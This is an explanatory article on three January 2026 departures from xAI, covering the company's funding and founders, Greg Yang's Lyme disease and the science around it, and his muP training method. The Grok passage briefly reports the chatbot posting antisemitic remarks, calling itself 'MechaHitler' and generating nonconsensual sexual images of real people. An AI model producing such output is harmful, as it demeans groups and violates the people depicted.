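# The departures of Greg Yang, Sulaiman Ghori and Zeeshan Patel from xAI in January 2026

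## What was xAI in January 2026, and who left that month?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, started in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot built on them, and since March 2025 it has owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. In January 2026 three of its people announced, over eleven days, that they had left or were stepping down. Greg Yang was one of the eleven researchers and engineers who had founded the company with Musk. Sulaiman Ghori was an engineer, and Zeeshan Patel was the first person xAI had hired to build a video model. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, three days after the last of these announcements, and has since renamed it twice; it now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

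### Founding and aims

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, and Musk announced it on 12 July. Its stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Musk also had a commercial aim, and two days after the launch he called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He had helped to create OpenAI but left its board in 2018, and later attacked its for-profit arm and its closeness to Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI.

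In March 2023, the month of the Nevada filing, Musk joined researchers and executives in calling on developers to pause training powerful AI models for six months. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that it looked odd to call for a pause while trying to speed up one's own project. xAI did take on a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential danger from rapid AI development. It also registered as a public-benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024.

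### Grok, X and the staff

The first Grok appeared on X in November 2023. Grok 2 followed in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the developer strengthens behaviour that scores well. Recent models learned to work through a problem before answering in this way. xAI focused on pretraining for Grok 3 and on reasoning for Grok 4, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

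At the Grok 4 launch, Musk called the model "the smartest AI in the world" and rated it above almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. A day earlier, the chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI staff had to delete the posts. Another scandal was still running in January 2026. Users had flooded X with nonconsensual sexual images of real people generated by Grok, and governments in several parts of the world were asking questions. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that xAI eventually said it had changed the chatbot to block such images.

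When xAI launched, it described itself as separate from X Corp., the company that ran Twitter, but promised to work closely with it. xAI bought X's parent company on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported in Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The all-share deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Later figures for "xAI" therefore often cover both the AI laboratory and the much older social network. The company had revenue of about $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

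xAI had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, but most of them did not build models. One headcount in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* included 900 people who worked solely as "AI tutors", preparing and labelling the data that xAI used to train Grok. The company reportedly laid off roughly 500 of them in September 2025. If both figures describe the same payroll, engineers, researchers and all other staff came to a little over 300, and the total after the layoffs was around 700. Those are rough numbers, but they fit xAI's own description of itself in January 2026 as "a small team".

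### Money and valuation

On 6 January 2026 xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target, in a Series E round, the fifth lettered stage in which private companies commonly sell shares to investors. The investors included Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, with the chipmaker Nvidia and Cisco Investments as "strategic" backers. Silberling (2026) noted in *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding* that xAI did not disclose whether the money was equity or debt. xAI would have to repay debt however the business performed, whereas shareholders would bear the loss if it failed.

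In the same announcement, xAI reported about 600 million monthly active users "across the 𝕏 and Grok apps", a combined total that doesn't show how many used Grok. It also reported having more than one million "H100 GPU equivalents", a unit that expresses the computing power of a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100 processors. xAI planned to spend most of the $20 billion on more of this hardware and on new models and products, but it published no breakdown.

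xAI gave no valuation in the announcement. The usual figure of about $230 billion comes from press reports, among them The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). It was a modest step up from the $200 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025), which appeared in September, and almost three times the price that Musk had set on xAI in the X merger of March 2025. All of these are prices that a limited group of investors, or Musk himself, agreed in private deals. No public market had tested them.

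Tesla invested $2 billion in the round, a tenth of the total, for slightly under one per cent of xAI at the reported valuation. Musk ran both companies, and by March 2026 Tesla shareholders were suing him for breach of fiduciary duty. According to The Next Web, they argued that he had in effect steered their capital into his own private venture. Tesla's holding became nearly 19 million SpaceX shares after the February acquisition, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026).

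So xAI was not short of investors when the three men left. It was, however, spending far more than it earned.

### What Musk was promising

Musk's main promise to staff and investors concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* defines as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. There is no agreed test for AGI, so whether a company has reached it depends heavily on who is judging and on which tasks. At a private company-wide meeting in December 2025, Musk told employees that xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026, and that it could become the market leader if it survived the next two to three years. Entrepreneur based its account of the meeting on a Business Insider report.

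On 6 January xAI stated that Grok 5 was "currently in training", but gave no release date and did not call the model AGI. On 22 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than 2027. He predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. Crowdfund Insider's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Smarter Than Humanity by 2030* (2026) quotes the remarks, which were about AI in general, not Grok.

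This timetable was a year or two later than the one Musk had given in April 2024, though PPC Land described it as an acceleration on earlier industry forecasts. Musk had told Nicolai Tangen, head of the fund manager Norges Bank Investment Management, that AI smarter than any one human would probably arrive around the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.

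Grok 5 was also delayed. Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026 instead (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). A week before that release, Musk wrote on X that Grok 4.7 was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI*, 2026). On 10 November, ten months after xAI had described Grok 5 as in training, he announced that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning. He said an engineering rewrite was one reason for the long wait, according to EconoTimes (*Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026).

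### The founding team

The xAI website listed twelve men at the launch, including Musk. Most had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London. The best known was Jimmy Ba. He and Diederik Kingma wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for deciding how much to change each of a neural network's weights at each training step. Metz and McBride reported in July 2023 that the paper had 95,460 citations, making it the most-cited work in AI.

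Later reports describe the founders' jobs at xAI. Nolan covers Ba, Tony Wu and Kyle Kosic, The Next Web covers Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) covers Guodong Zhang. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Toby Pohlen led Macrohard, xAI's project to build AI agents that do office work on a computer, but he may not have held the post in January. The Decoder (2026) adds detail on several of the men's earlier careers.

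| Founder | Previous employer | Role at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX and other companies, which he continued to run | Founder and chief executive |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Chief engineer |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Led research and safety |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google, Stanford University | Led the reasoning team |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Oversaw infrastructure |
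| Christian Szegedy | Google | Founding researcher |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Founding researcher |
| Toby Pohlen | Google | Led Macrohard |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Founding researcher |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto, with an internship at DeepMind | Oversaw the image generation product |
| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | Led the pretraining team |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Musk's "right-hand operator", in Business Insider's phrase |

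Some reports count twelve xAI founders, including Musk, while others leave him out and count eleven co-founders. Neither Ghori nor Patel was a founder. Ghori's title was "Member of Technical Staff", which AI companies give to engineers and researchers of widely differing seniority, and Patel joined only in May 2025.

### The month's departures

- About 15 January: Ti Morse, host of the podcast *Relentless*, published an hour-long interview with Ghori about work inside xAI. Tech Politics' *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* gives the date as 15 January, but reports differ by a day.
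- 19 January: Ghori announced in a post on X that he had left xAI.
- 20 January: Yang announced in a post on X that he was stepping down to recover from Lyme disease and would stay on as an informal adviser, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reported the same day.
- 30 January: Patel, who had worked on the video generator Grok Imagine, announced in a post on X that he had left, and both LatestLY's *Zeeshan Patel Leaves xAI* (2026) and Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk's xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026) carried the news that day.

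These are the dates of the announcements, not necessarily the last days of work. Patel wrote that he had left "recently", so his job ended at some point before 30 January. Wayt and Holmes, in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers*, also place Ghori's exit shortly after the podcast came out. Yang's break was the least complete of the three, since he kept an advisory role. Nolan counts him among the founders who had departed, while *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* says he "stepped back".

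## Why did Greg Yang leave?

Greg Yang said he stepped down because of illness. In his post of 20 January, he wrote that after months of fatigue, a doctor had diagnosed him with Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. He believed overwork at xAI had brought out an infection he had carried for a long time. Press coverage suggests no other reason for his exit. His theory about overwork is harder to assess, because most of the relevant research concerns other illnesses.

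### The announcement

According to Business Insider's *xAI cofounder is taking a step back*, Yang wrote in the post that he had fallen ill in early 2025. Weeks after he thought he had recovered, he was still tired and noticed that he had less energy and creativity than before. The fatigue then got worse. A workout or certain foods could exhaust him for days, and one week he slept 12 hours a day without recovering.

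Yang went through several rounds of testing before his doctor diagnosed Lyme disease, which Yang called "famously hard to diagnose". The diagnosis surprised him because he could not remember a tick bite. He thought he had probably caught the infection long before, but had noticed no symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system".

Yang wrote that he would move immediately to an informal advisory role and "go founder mode on my health". "Founder mode" is Silicon Valley slang for running a company hands-on instead of delegating to managers. He felt lucky to have found the disease relatively early. Although he blamed hard work for his symptoms, he wanted to "fix it so I can push myself even harder when I rebound".

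Musk replied that he hoped Yang would "get well soon", and added: "Maybe Grok will find a cure!"

### The advisory role

News outlets working from the same post disagreed about whether Yang had left. Bloomberg Law used "leaves" in its headline, while Business Insider wrote that he was "shifting into an advisory role".

It is reasonable to say Yang left his job, since an informal adviser does not usually have regular duties. "Resigned" goes further than his reported words, in which he described a change of role and said he hoped to recover. But he did not say there that he would return to xAI full-time.

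Little is public about the role. The January reports don't give its duties, hours, pay or end date, and SpaceX bought xAI 13 days after the announcement. At the end of July 2026, IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026) still described Yang as having moved to an informal advisory role. The article, which summarises a Business Insider piece on illness among AI leaders, repeated his January remarks about sleeping 12 hours a day and had no news of his treatment or recovery.

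### Lyme disease and its tests

Several species of *Borrelia* bacteria cause Lyme disease, mainly *B. burgdorferi* in the United States (Cara, 2026, *New York's Latest Tourist?*). Many patients first get a spreading rash, often with fever, headache and tiredness, within about a month of a tick bite. Untreated, the infection can reach the joints, heart and nervous system. Most people recover after a few weeks of antibiotics.

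Patients often do not remember a bite. Young ticks, which cause many infections, are about the size of a poppy seed, and their bites are usually painless. Some patients never get the rash, or get it where they cannot see it. Doctors then rely on blood tests. The standard tests detect antibodies, the proteins the immune system makes against a particular microbe, rather than the bacteria themselves.

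The testing has two steps:

1. The laboratory runs a sensitive screening test, usually an enzyme immunoassay. Technicians expose the patient's blood serum to *Borrelia* proteins, and any antibodies that stick to them produce a measurable signal. If the result is negative, testing stops.
2. If the result is positive or borderline, the laboratory runs another test on the same sample. Traditionally this is a Western blot, which separates the bacterial proteins into bands and shows which of them the antibodies recognise. Under the usual US criteria, a positive result for IgG, the longer-lasting type of antibody, needs at least five of ten listed bands. IgM antibodies appear earlier. They need two of three bands, and count only during the first month of illness. Since 2019, US laboratories have also been able to use a different immunoassay in place of the blot.

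Doctors treat the result as positive only if the sample tests positive in both steps. This reduces false positives, since antibodies against other microbes sometimes stick to one or two *Borrelia* proteins.

Antibody testing can miss an early infection because the body needs several weeks to make enough antibodies. Someone tested a few days after the rash appears may well get a negative result, so doctors normally treat a typical rash without waiting for a blood test. Antibodies can also stay in the blood for years after antibiotics have killed the bacteria, so a positive result does not show when the person caught Lyme disease or whether it explains their present symptoms. A doctor has to judge that from the symptoms, the patient's likely exposure to ticks and the other possible causes.

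The press reports on Yang do not name his tests or give their results, so they give outsiders no basis to confirm or dispute what his doctor concluded.

### Fatigue after treatment

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says about 5 to 10 per cent of people who take a standard course of antibiotics for Lyme disease have fatigue, pain or difficulty thinking that lasts more than six months. Doctors call this post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome. Nobody has established its cause. Researchers have proposed that fragments of dead bacteria keep provoking the immune system, that the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, or that the infection leaves lasting changes in the nervous system.

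The problem may not be specific to Lyme disease. The National Academies' *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses* (2025) compares the symptoms of lasting illness after Lyme disease with those of long COVID and ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). Fatigue, pain, poor sleep and trouble with memory are common in all three. It is uncertain how often patients with lasting illness after Lyme disease have post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after physical or mental effort, because studies of these patients have not measured it separately from general fatigue.

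More antibiotics do not seem to be a good treatment for most of these patients. Klempner and colleagues (2001), in *Two Controlled Trials of Antibiotic Treatment in Patients with Persistent Symptoms and a History of Lyme Disease*, gave 129 people either a placebo or 90 days of antibiotics, the first 30 of them intravenous. The treated patients improved no more than the others. Results were more mixed in a smaller trial by Krupp and colleagues (2003), *Study and Treatment of Post Lyme Disease*, which gave 55 severely fatigued patients either 28 days of an intravenous antibiotic or a placebo. Fatigue improved in 64 per cent of the antibiotic group and about 19 per cent of the placebo group, but thinking speed did not improve. Krupp and colleagues did not recommend the treatment. Some patients needed hospital care for complications, and many in the antibiotic group guessed which treatment they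 were getting, which makes a subjective measure such as fatigue less reliable.

"Chronic Lyme disease" is a different and much more disputed idea. Its supporters believe that *Borrelia* often survives standard antibiotics and that most doctors overlook the infection. Cara (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science* that in May 2026 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a Lyme plan that combined more research money with some of these beliefs. Adam Gaffney, a critical care physician, told Cara that the plan was a "love letter to medical pseudoscience". Jake Scott, also a physician, argued in CIDRAP's *The wrong cure* that it validated a diagnosis "that often isn't there". This dispute concerns national policy and a loosely defined group of patients. Yang's reported remarks refer simply to Lyme disease, and he did not take a side.

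### Can overwork bring out an old infection?

There is fairly good evidence that long periods of stress affect the immune system. *Psychological Stress and the Human Immune System* (Segerstrom and Miller, 2004) pooled results from more than 300 articles. Stress lasting minutes tended to raise some of the body's fast, general defences, whereas stress lasting months or years was associated with several kinds of weaker immune response. Most of these were laboratory measurements, and people whose blood samples show such changes do not always become ill.

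An experiment with cold viruses comes closer to actual illness. For *Psychological Stress and Susceptibility to the Common Cold*, Cohen, Tyrrell and Smith (1991) questioned 394 healthy volunteers about stress, gave them nose drops containing a virus and quarantined them. About 27 per cent of the least stressed developed a cold, compared with 47 per cent of the most stressed. Since everyone had received a virus, the difference could not come from stressed people being exposed to more germs.

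People who work long hours also tend to get more infections. *Long working hours and risk of 50 health conditions and mortality outcomes* (Ervasti et al., 2021) followed employees in four European countries. In the main group, which was Finnish, those who worked 55 hours a week or more had an infection rate over a third higher than those who worked standard hours. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

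Yang, however, suggested that strain had exposed an infection he already had. Lyme disease can cause new symptoms long after infection. *The Clinical Evolution of Lyme Arthritis* (Steere, Schoen and Taylor, 1987) followed 55 patients whose early rash was not treated with antibiotics. About six in ten later developed arthritis, some as long as two years after the infection began. But these were joint problems, and the study did not test whether stress had triggered them.

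The best-known examples of stress reviving an old infection involve herpesviruses, which can lie dormant inside cells for life. Medical students have shown signs of renewed Epstein-Barr virus activity around exams. The bacterium *Borrelia* survives in the body differently, and there is no comparable body of human research on whether stress revives it. It is therefore plausible that stress could revive Lyme disease, but the idea is largely untested.

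Timing doesn't help much either, because symptoms that appear during a period of hard work could fit both explanations. An illness that is already developing makes the same job feel harder, and people in demanding jobs may notice a loss of stamina sooner than others.

### Fidji Simo and Lilian Weng

Two other prominent people left senior jobs at AI companies for health reasons in July 2026. Fidji Simo was OpenAI's "CEO of AGI deployment" and reported directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a nervous system disorder that causes a racing heart and dizziness on standing, along with fatigue and difficulty thinking. She had been on medical leave since April after a severe flare-up, according to AFP's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026).

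Simo developed POTS in 2019, about six years before she joined OpenAI, so the job cannot have caused it, though it could have made it worse. In August she told Forlini (2026), in *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS*, that she was "physically the worst I've ever been", but she did not blame her workload. She was still advising OpenAI and was in a Slack channel with its leaders. She was also building up ChronicleBio, which she had co-founded to find treatments for POTS and similar illnesses by analysing patients' blood.

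Lilian Weng directly blamed work when she announced on 28 July that she was stepping down from Thinking Machines Lab. She had co-founded the company in February 2025 with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and four others. She did not name a diagnosis, but wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She had also felt guilty about taking sick leave while the company was rushing to release Inkling, its first open-weight model, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*.

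OpenAI confirmed the next day that Weng was returning to work on using AI to build better AI. Her move suggests that she objected to the demands of running a start-up, not to AI research itself. Ramesh expected the new job to have clearer boundaries, but Weng had not yet had time to find out whether it did.

| | Greg Yang | Fidji Simo | Lilian Weng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | xAI | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab |
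| Health problem | Lyme disease | POTS | Frequent illness, no diagnosis named |
| Start | Symptoms from early 2025, infection probably much older in his view | 2019 | About seven months before she left |
| Own view of work's part | Weakened his immune system and made symptoms noticeable | Did not blame it in her August interview | Stress and workload went beyond what her health could bear |
| Next step | Informal adviser to xAI | Part-time adviser to OpenAI, treatment and ChronicleBio | New job at OpenAI |

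Very long hours are familiar in the industry. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, staff at OpenAI work "996", meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. That is 72 hours a week, far above the 55-hour threshold in the European study. The newsletter's writer, an AI practitioner, argues that tired researchers think more narrowly and less creatively, but this is an opinion about the quality of their work, not a finding about disease.

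Yang and Weng can reliably describe how their jobs felt and why they stopped. Like any patient, they are less able to know what made them ill. Three cases also cannot show whether AI companies make people sick more often than other employers do. These three are known because they were senior, became ill and chose to write or talk about it. Colleagues who worked the same hours and stayed well did not make the news, and neither did junior staff who left quietly. A proper test would compare illness among all employees, including former ones, with illness among similar people working shorter hours, and would account for conditions that began before the job, such as Simo's.

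## How does the training method that Greg Yang developed work?

Greg Yang developed Maximal Update Parametrization, or muP, at Microsoft Research before he co-founded xAI. muP is a set of rules for scaling a neural network's starting weights and learning rates with its width, the number of units in each layer. Settings that suit a small network then also suit a much larger one, so engineers can search for good settings on the small network, which takes less computing power, and copy them to the large one. Yang and his co-authors named this procedure muTransfer.

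### Why large models are hard to tune

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, software measures the network's error, called the loss, on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose or fell slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate determines how far the weights move. Training makes little progress in the time available if the rate is very low, but a very high rate makes the weights overshoot and can cause divergence, in which the loss grows out of control.

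No general formula gives the best learning rate for a new network, so engineers try several values and keep the one that works best. They do the same for other hyperparameters, such as the spread of the random starting weights. This search takes little compute for a small network, but Microsoft's *µTransfer* (2022) describes the largest models as "too expensive to train more than once".

The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, which makes it hard to tune a small version of the model and reuse its settings on a larger one. A hidden layer that connects 256 units to 256 others has about 65,000 weights, while one that connects 8,192 units to 8,192 others has about 67 million. Each unit in the wider layer adds up 32 times as many inputs, so the same small change to every weight can have a much larger effect.

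Yang, Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They trained a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, at widths from 256 to 8192. With the default scaling in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold across that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest, or made its training diverge.

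### Yang's route to the problem

Yang earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Harvard, where the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau and the computer scientist Alexander Rush advised him. He won Harvard's Hoopes Prize for his undergraduate thesis and an honourable mention for the Morgan Prize, a US award for undergraduate mathematics research. He then joined Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, according to a speaker biography from DataSig, a British mathematics research programme. Lifeboat Foundation's *Large N Limits* dates his bachelor's degree to 2018.

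From 2019, Yang wrote a series of papers, later called *Tensor Programs*, about what happens to a neural network as its width goes to infinity. Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, but it can be easier to analyse than a real one. In Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, Yang and his co-author Edward Hu compared the approach to fluid dynamics, where physicists get good results by treating a fluid as continuous and ignoring its atoms.

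A Tensor Program is a calculation made up of matrix multiplications and simple functions applied separately to each number in a list. On his homepage, Yang wrote that practically any computation in deep learning fits this form, including the entire training of a language model. In a very wide network, the thousands of numbers in one layer behave roughly like independent draws from a single probability distribution. Using Yang's "Master Theorem", a mathematician can mechanically calculate how that distribution changes with each operation, and so follow a few distributions through training instead of millions of separate numbers.

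Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, used this technique to classify the possible ways of scaling starting weights and learning rates with width. Some make a network's internal values blow up as it widens, and some leave the network unable to learn at all. They proved that every other scaling in the family they studied has one of two outcomes in the infinite-width limit:

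- The network learns features, meaning that its internal representation of the data changes usefully during training.
- The representation stays essentially as it was at the random start, and the network behaves like a simpler statistical model known as a kernel method.

With PyTorch's default scaling, training diverges as a network gets wider unless the learning rate is reduced in inverse proportion to width. With that correction, the network no longer learns features in the limit of infinite width. Yang and Hu showed the effect of feature learning with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, where networks don't learn features, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that learned features, cities and states separated into groups as width increased.

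muP is the scaling that lets every layer change as much as possible without blowing up, hence "maximal update". The practical idea was older than much of the theory. Yang recalled on his homepage that he and his colleagues had finished most of the basic muTransfer experiments before he started writing the second numbered paper. He wrote the papers in between to give the method a proper foundation.

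### The central-limit example

The mathematics behind muP starts with a fact about adding random numbers. Suppose x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation). Their sum typically has a size of about √n, not n, because positive and negative values partly cancel. By the central limit theorem, the sum multiplied by 1/√n approaches a bell curve with a fixed width as n grows. Multiplying by 1/n instead shrinks the sum to zero, and without any rescaling its spread keeps growing.

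*Tensor Programs V* turns this into a small tuning problem. Suppose you want to choose a number c that minimises the average value of

f(c(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ))

for some fixed function f. The best c depends on n, because the sum gets larger as n grows. But if you write c = α/√n and search for the best α, the answer settles down to a fixed value when n is large.

For example, suppose the best α is 2. Then the best c is 0.2 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 10,000. Copying c from the small problem to the large one would give a value ten times too large, but copying α would be about right. In a neural network, the random numbers correspond to the starting weights, c to a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, and f to the network's performance after training. muP corresponds to the change from c to α.

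A network's hyperparameters affect one another. If engineers rescale the learning rate correctly but leave the starting weights on the wrong scale, the best learning rate will still change with the network's width to compensate. muP therefore changes several settings together.

Sums grow like √n when the numbers have a mean of zero, because they tend to cancel, and like n otherwise. The starting weights are random and mostly cancel, but the updates made during training do not, because they come from the same data that later passes through the network. The updates therefore need different scaling from the starting weights.

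### A network small enough to work out by hand

The paper shows the effect in a network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of n units. Each hidden unit has an input weight, U, and an output weight, V. The network multiplies the input x by every U, multiplies each result by the matching V, and adds everything up:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)x

V·U stands for the sum in brackets. Under standard scaling, the input weights start with variance 1 and the output weights with variance 1/n. The products mostly cancel, and the output is about the same size as x at any width.

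Now take one training step by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method that moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are

V′ = V + θU and U′ = U + θV

where θ is a number that depends on the training example and the error, and does not grow with n. Multiplying these out gives the new output:

f(x) = (V·U + θU·U + θV·V + θ²U·V)x

The problem is the term θU·U. The dot product U·U is a sum of n squares, which cannot cancel because squares are never negative. Their average is 1, so the sum is about n. After one step, this term is about 256θ in a network of width 256 and 8192θ in one of width 8192.

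Under muP, the output weights start much smaller, with variance 1/n². Their learning rate is 1/n, and that of the input weights is n. The output after one step becomes

f(x) = (V·U + (θ/n)U·U + θnV·V + θ²U·V)x

The table gives the approximate size of each term in the brackets.

| Term | Standard scaling | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting output, V·U | 1 | 1/√n |
| Change from updating V | θn | θ |
| Change from updating U | θ | θ |
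| Combined effect of both updates | θ² | θ²/√n |

In a wide muP network, the terms that contain 1/√n nearly vanish, and the output is about 2θx whatever the width.

Keeping standard scaling and dividing the whole network's learning rate by n would stop the blow-up, but it would also nearly freeze the input weights. Under standard scaling at width 8192, with θ equal to 1, a typical output weight moves by about 90 times its starting size in the first step, while a typical input weight moves by only about 1/90 of its starting size. A single lower rate would shrink both movements. Under muP, weights in both layers move by about their own starting size.

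Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Under standard scaling, some internal values grew too large in wide models after one training step, but the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, did not. A learning rate low enough to control those values left a wide model's embeddings almost unchanged. This is why a wide muP model can beat a standard one even when the standard model has a well-tuned learning rate.

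### The scaling rules

To extend the method to other networks, the paper sets three requirements. The values inside the network should stay about the same size at any width, the output should not grow with width, and every weight should change as much as it can without causing divergence. These requirements lead to different rules for different layers.

The table shows how each setting scales with width n, with the standard rule in brackets where it differs. "Constant" means the setting does not change with width. Engineers can multiply each entry by a constant of their choice.

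| Weights | Variance of starting weights | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Constant | n (constant) | Constant |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | Constant | 1/n (constant) |
| Output weights | 1/n² (1/n) | 1/n (constant) | 1/n (constant) |

Biases, which are numbers added to a unit's total, have the same learning rates as input weights and usually start at zero.

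**Hidden weights** connect one wide layer to another, so each unit adds up n inputs. The random starting weights partly cancel in that sum, so their typical size can be 1/√n (a variance of 1/n), but the updates reinforce one another, so each must be only about 1/n.

**Output weights** turn n hidden values into a fixed number of outputs, such as one score for each word in the vocabulary. Both the starting weights and the updates have a typical size of 1/n, so the starting variance is 1/n².

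**Input weights** connect a fixed number of inputs to the first wide layer. Each unit in that layer adds up the same number of inputs however wide the network is, so neither the starting weights nor the updates need to shrink as the network widens.

SGD and Adam need different learning rates because they treat gradients differently. SGD moves a weight in proportion to its gradient. Under muP, the gradients of hidden weights already shrink like 1/n, so a constant learning rate produces updates of the right size. Adam, which xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba helped invent, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This removes the shrinkage, so the learning rate has to fall like 1/n instead. The 2022 paper argued informally for the Adam rules, and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) supplied the formal theory.

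Transformers need one more change, to attention, the operation that lets a model draw on relevant words elsewhere in a text. Attention compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. If each list has d entries, the standard design divides this sum by √d. This scale is right at the start of training, when queries and keys are nearly unrelated and the products mostly cancel. During training, queries and keys become correlated and the sum grows in proportion to d, so muP divides by d. For lists of 64 entries, muP divides by 64 instead of 8, although engineers can add a constant that makes the two versions agree at one chosen size.

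### A worked example

Suppose an engineer tunes a Transformer of width 256 and finds that an Adam learning rate of 0.0032 works best for all its weights. The engineer now wants to train a version of width 8192, which is 32 times as wide. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, which later tested the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters, writes the rule for hidden layers as follows:

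new learning rate = tuned learning rate × small width ÷ large width

This gives 0.0032 × 256 ÷ 8192 = 0.0001. Each unit now adds up 32 times as many inputs, and the updates to its weights reinforce one another, so each weight should change by 1/32 as much.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 8192 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam learning rate, input weights | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | None |
| Adam learning rate, hidden weights | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | Divided by 32 |
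| Adam learning rate, output weights | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | Divided by 32 |
| Starting variance, hidden weights | 1/256 | 1/8192 | Divided by 32 |
| Starting variance, output weights | 1/256² | 1/8192² | Divided by 1,024 |

The engineer can leave these divisions to mup, a software package released by Yang and colleagues that works out the correct learning rate for each layer from one "master" rate. They warned that it is easy to make mistakes when programming the rules by hand. As a check, they suggested training networks of several widths for a few steps and comparing the typical size of the values in each layer. If those values steadily grow or shrink with width, something is wrong.

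The full muTransfer procedure has three steps:

1. Set up the large model according to muP.
2. Make a smaller version and search for its best hyperparameters.
3. Copy those hyperparameters to the large model, with the muP rules adjusting them for width.

### The 2022 experiments

On CIFAR-10, muP kept the best learning rate from drifting as networks got wider, so the same rate worked best at widths 128 and 8192. At any given rate, wider networks performed at least as well as narrower ones, which was not true under standard scaling.

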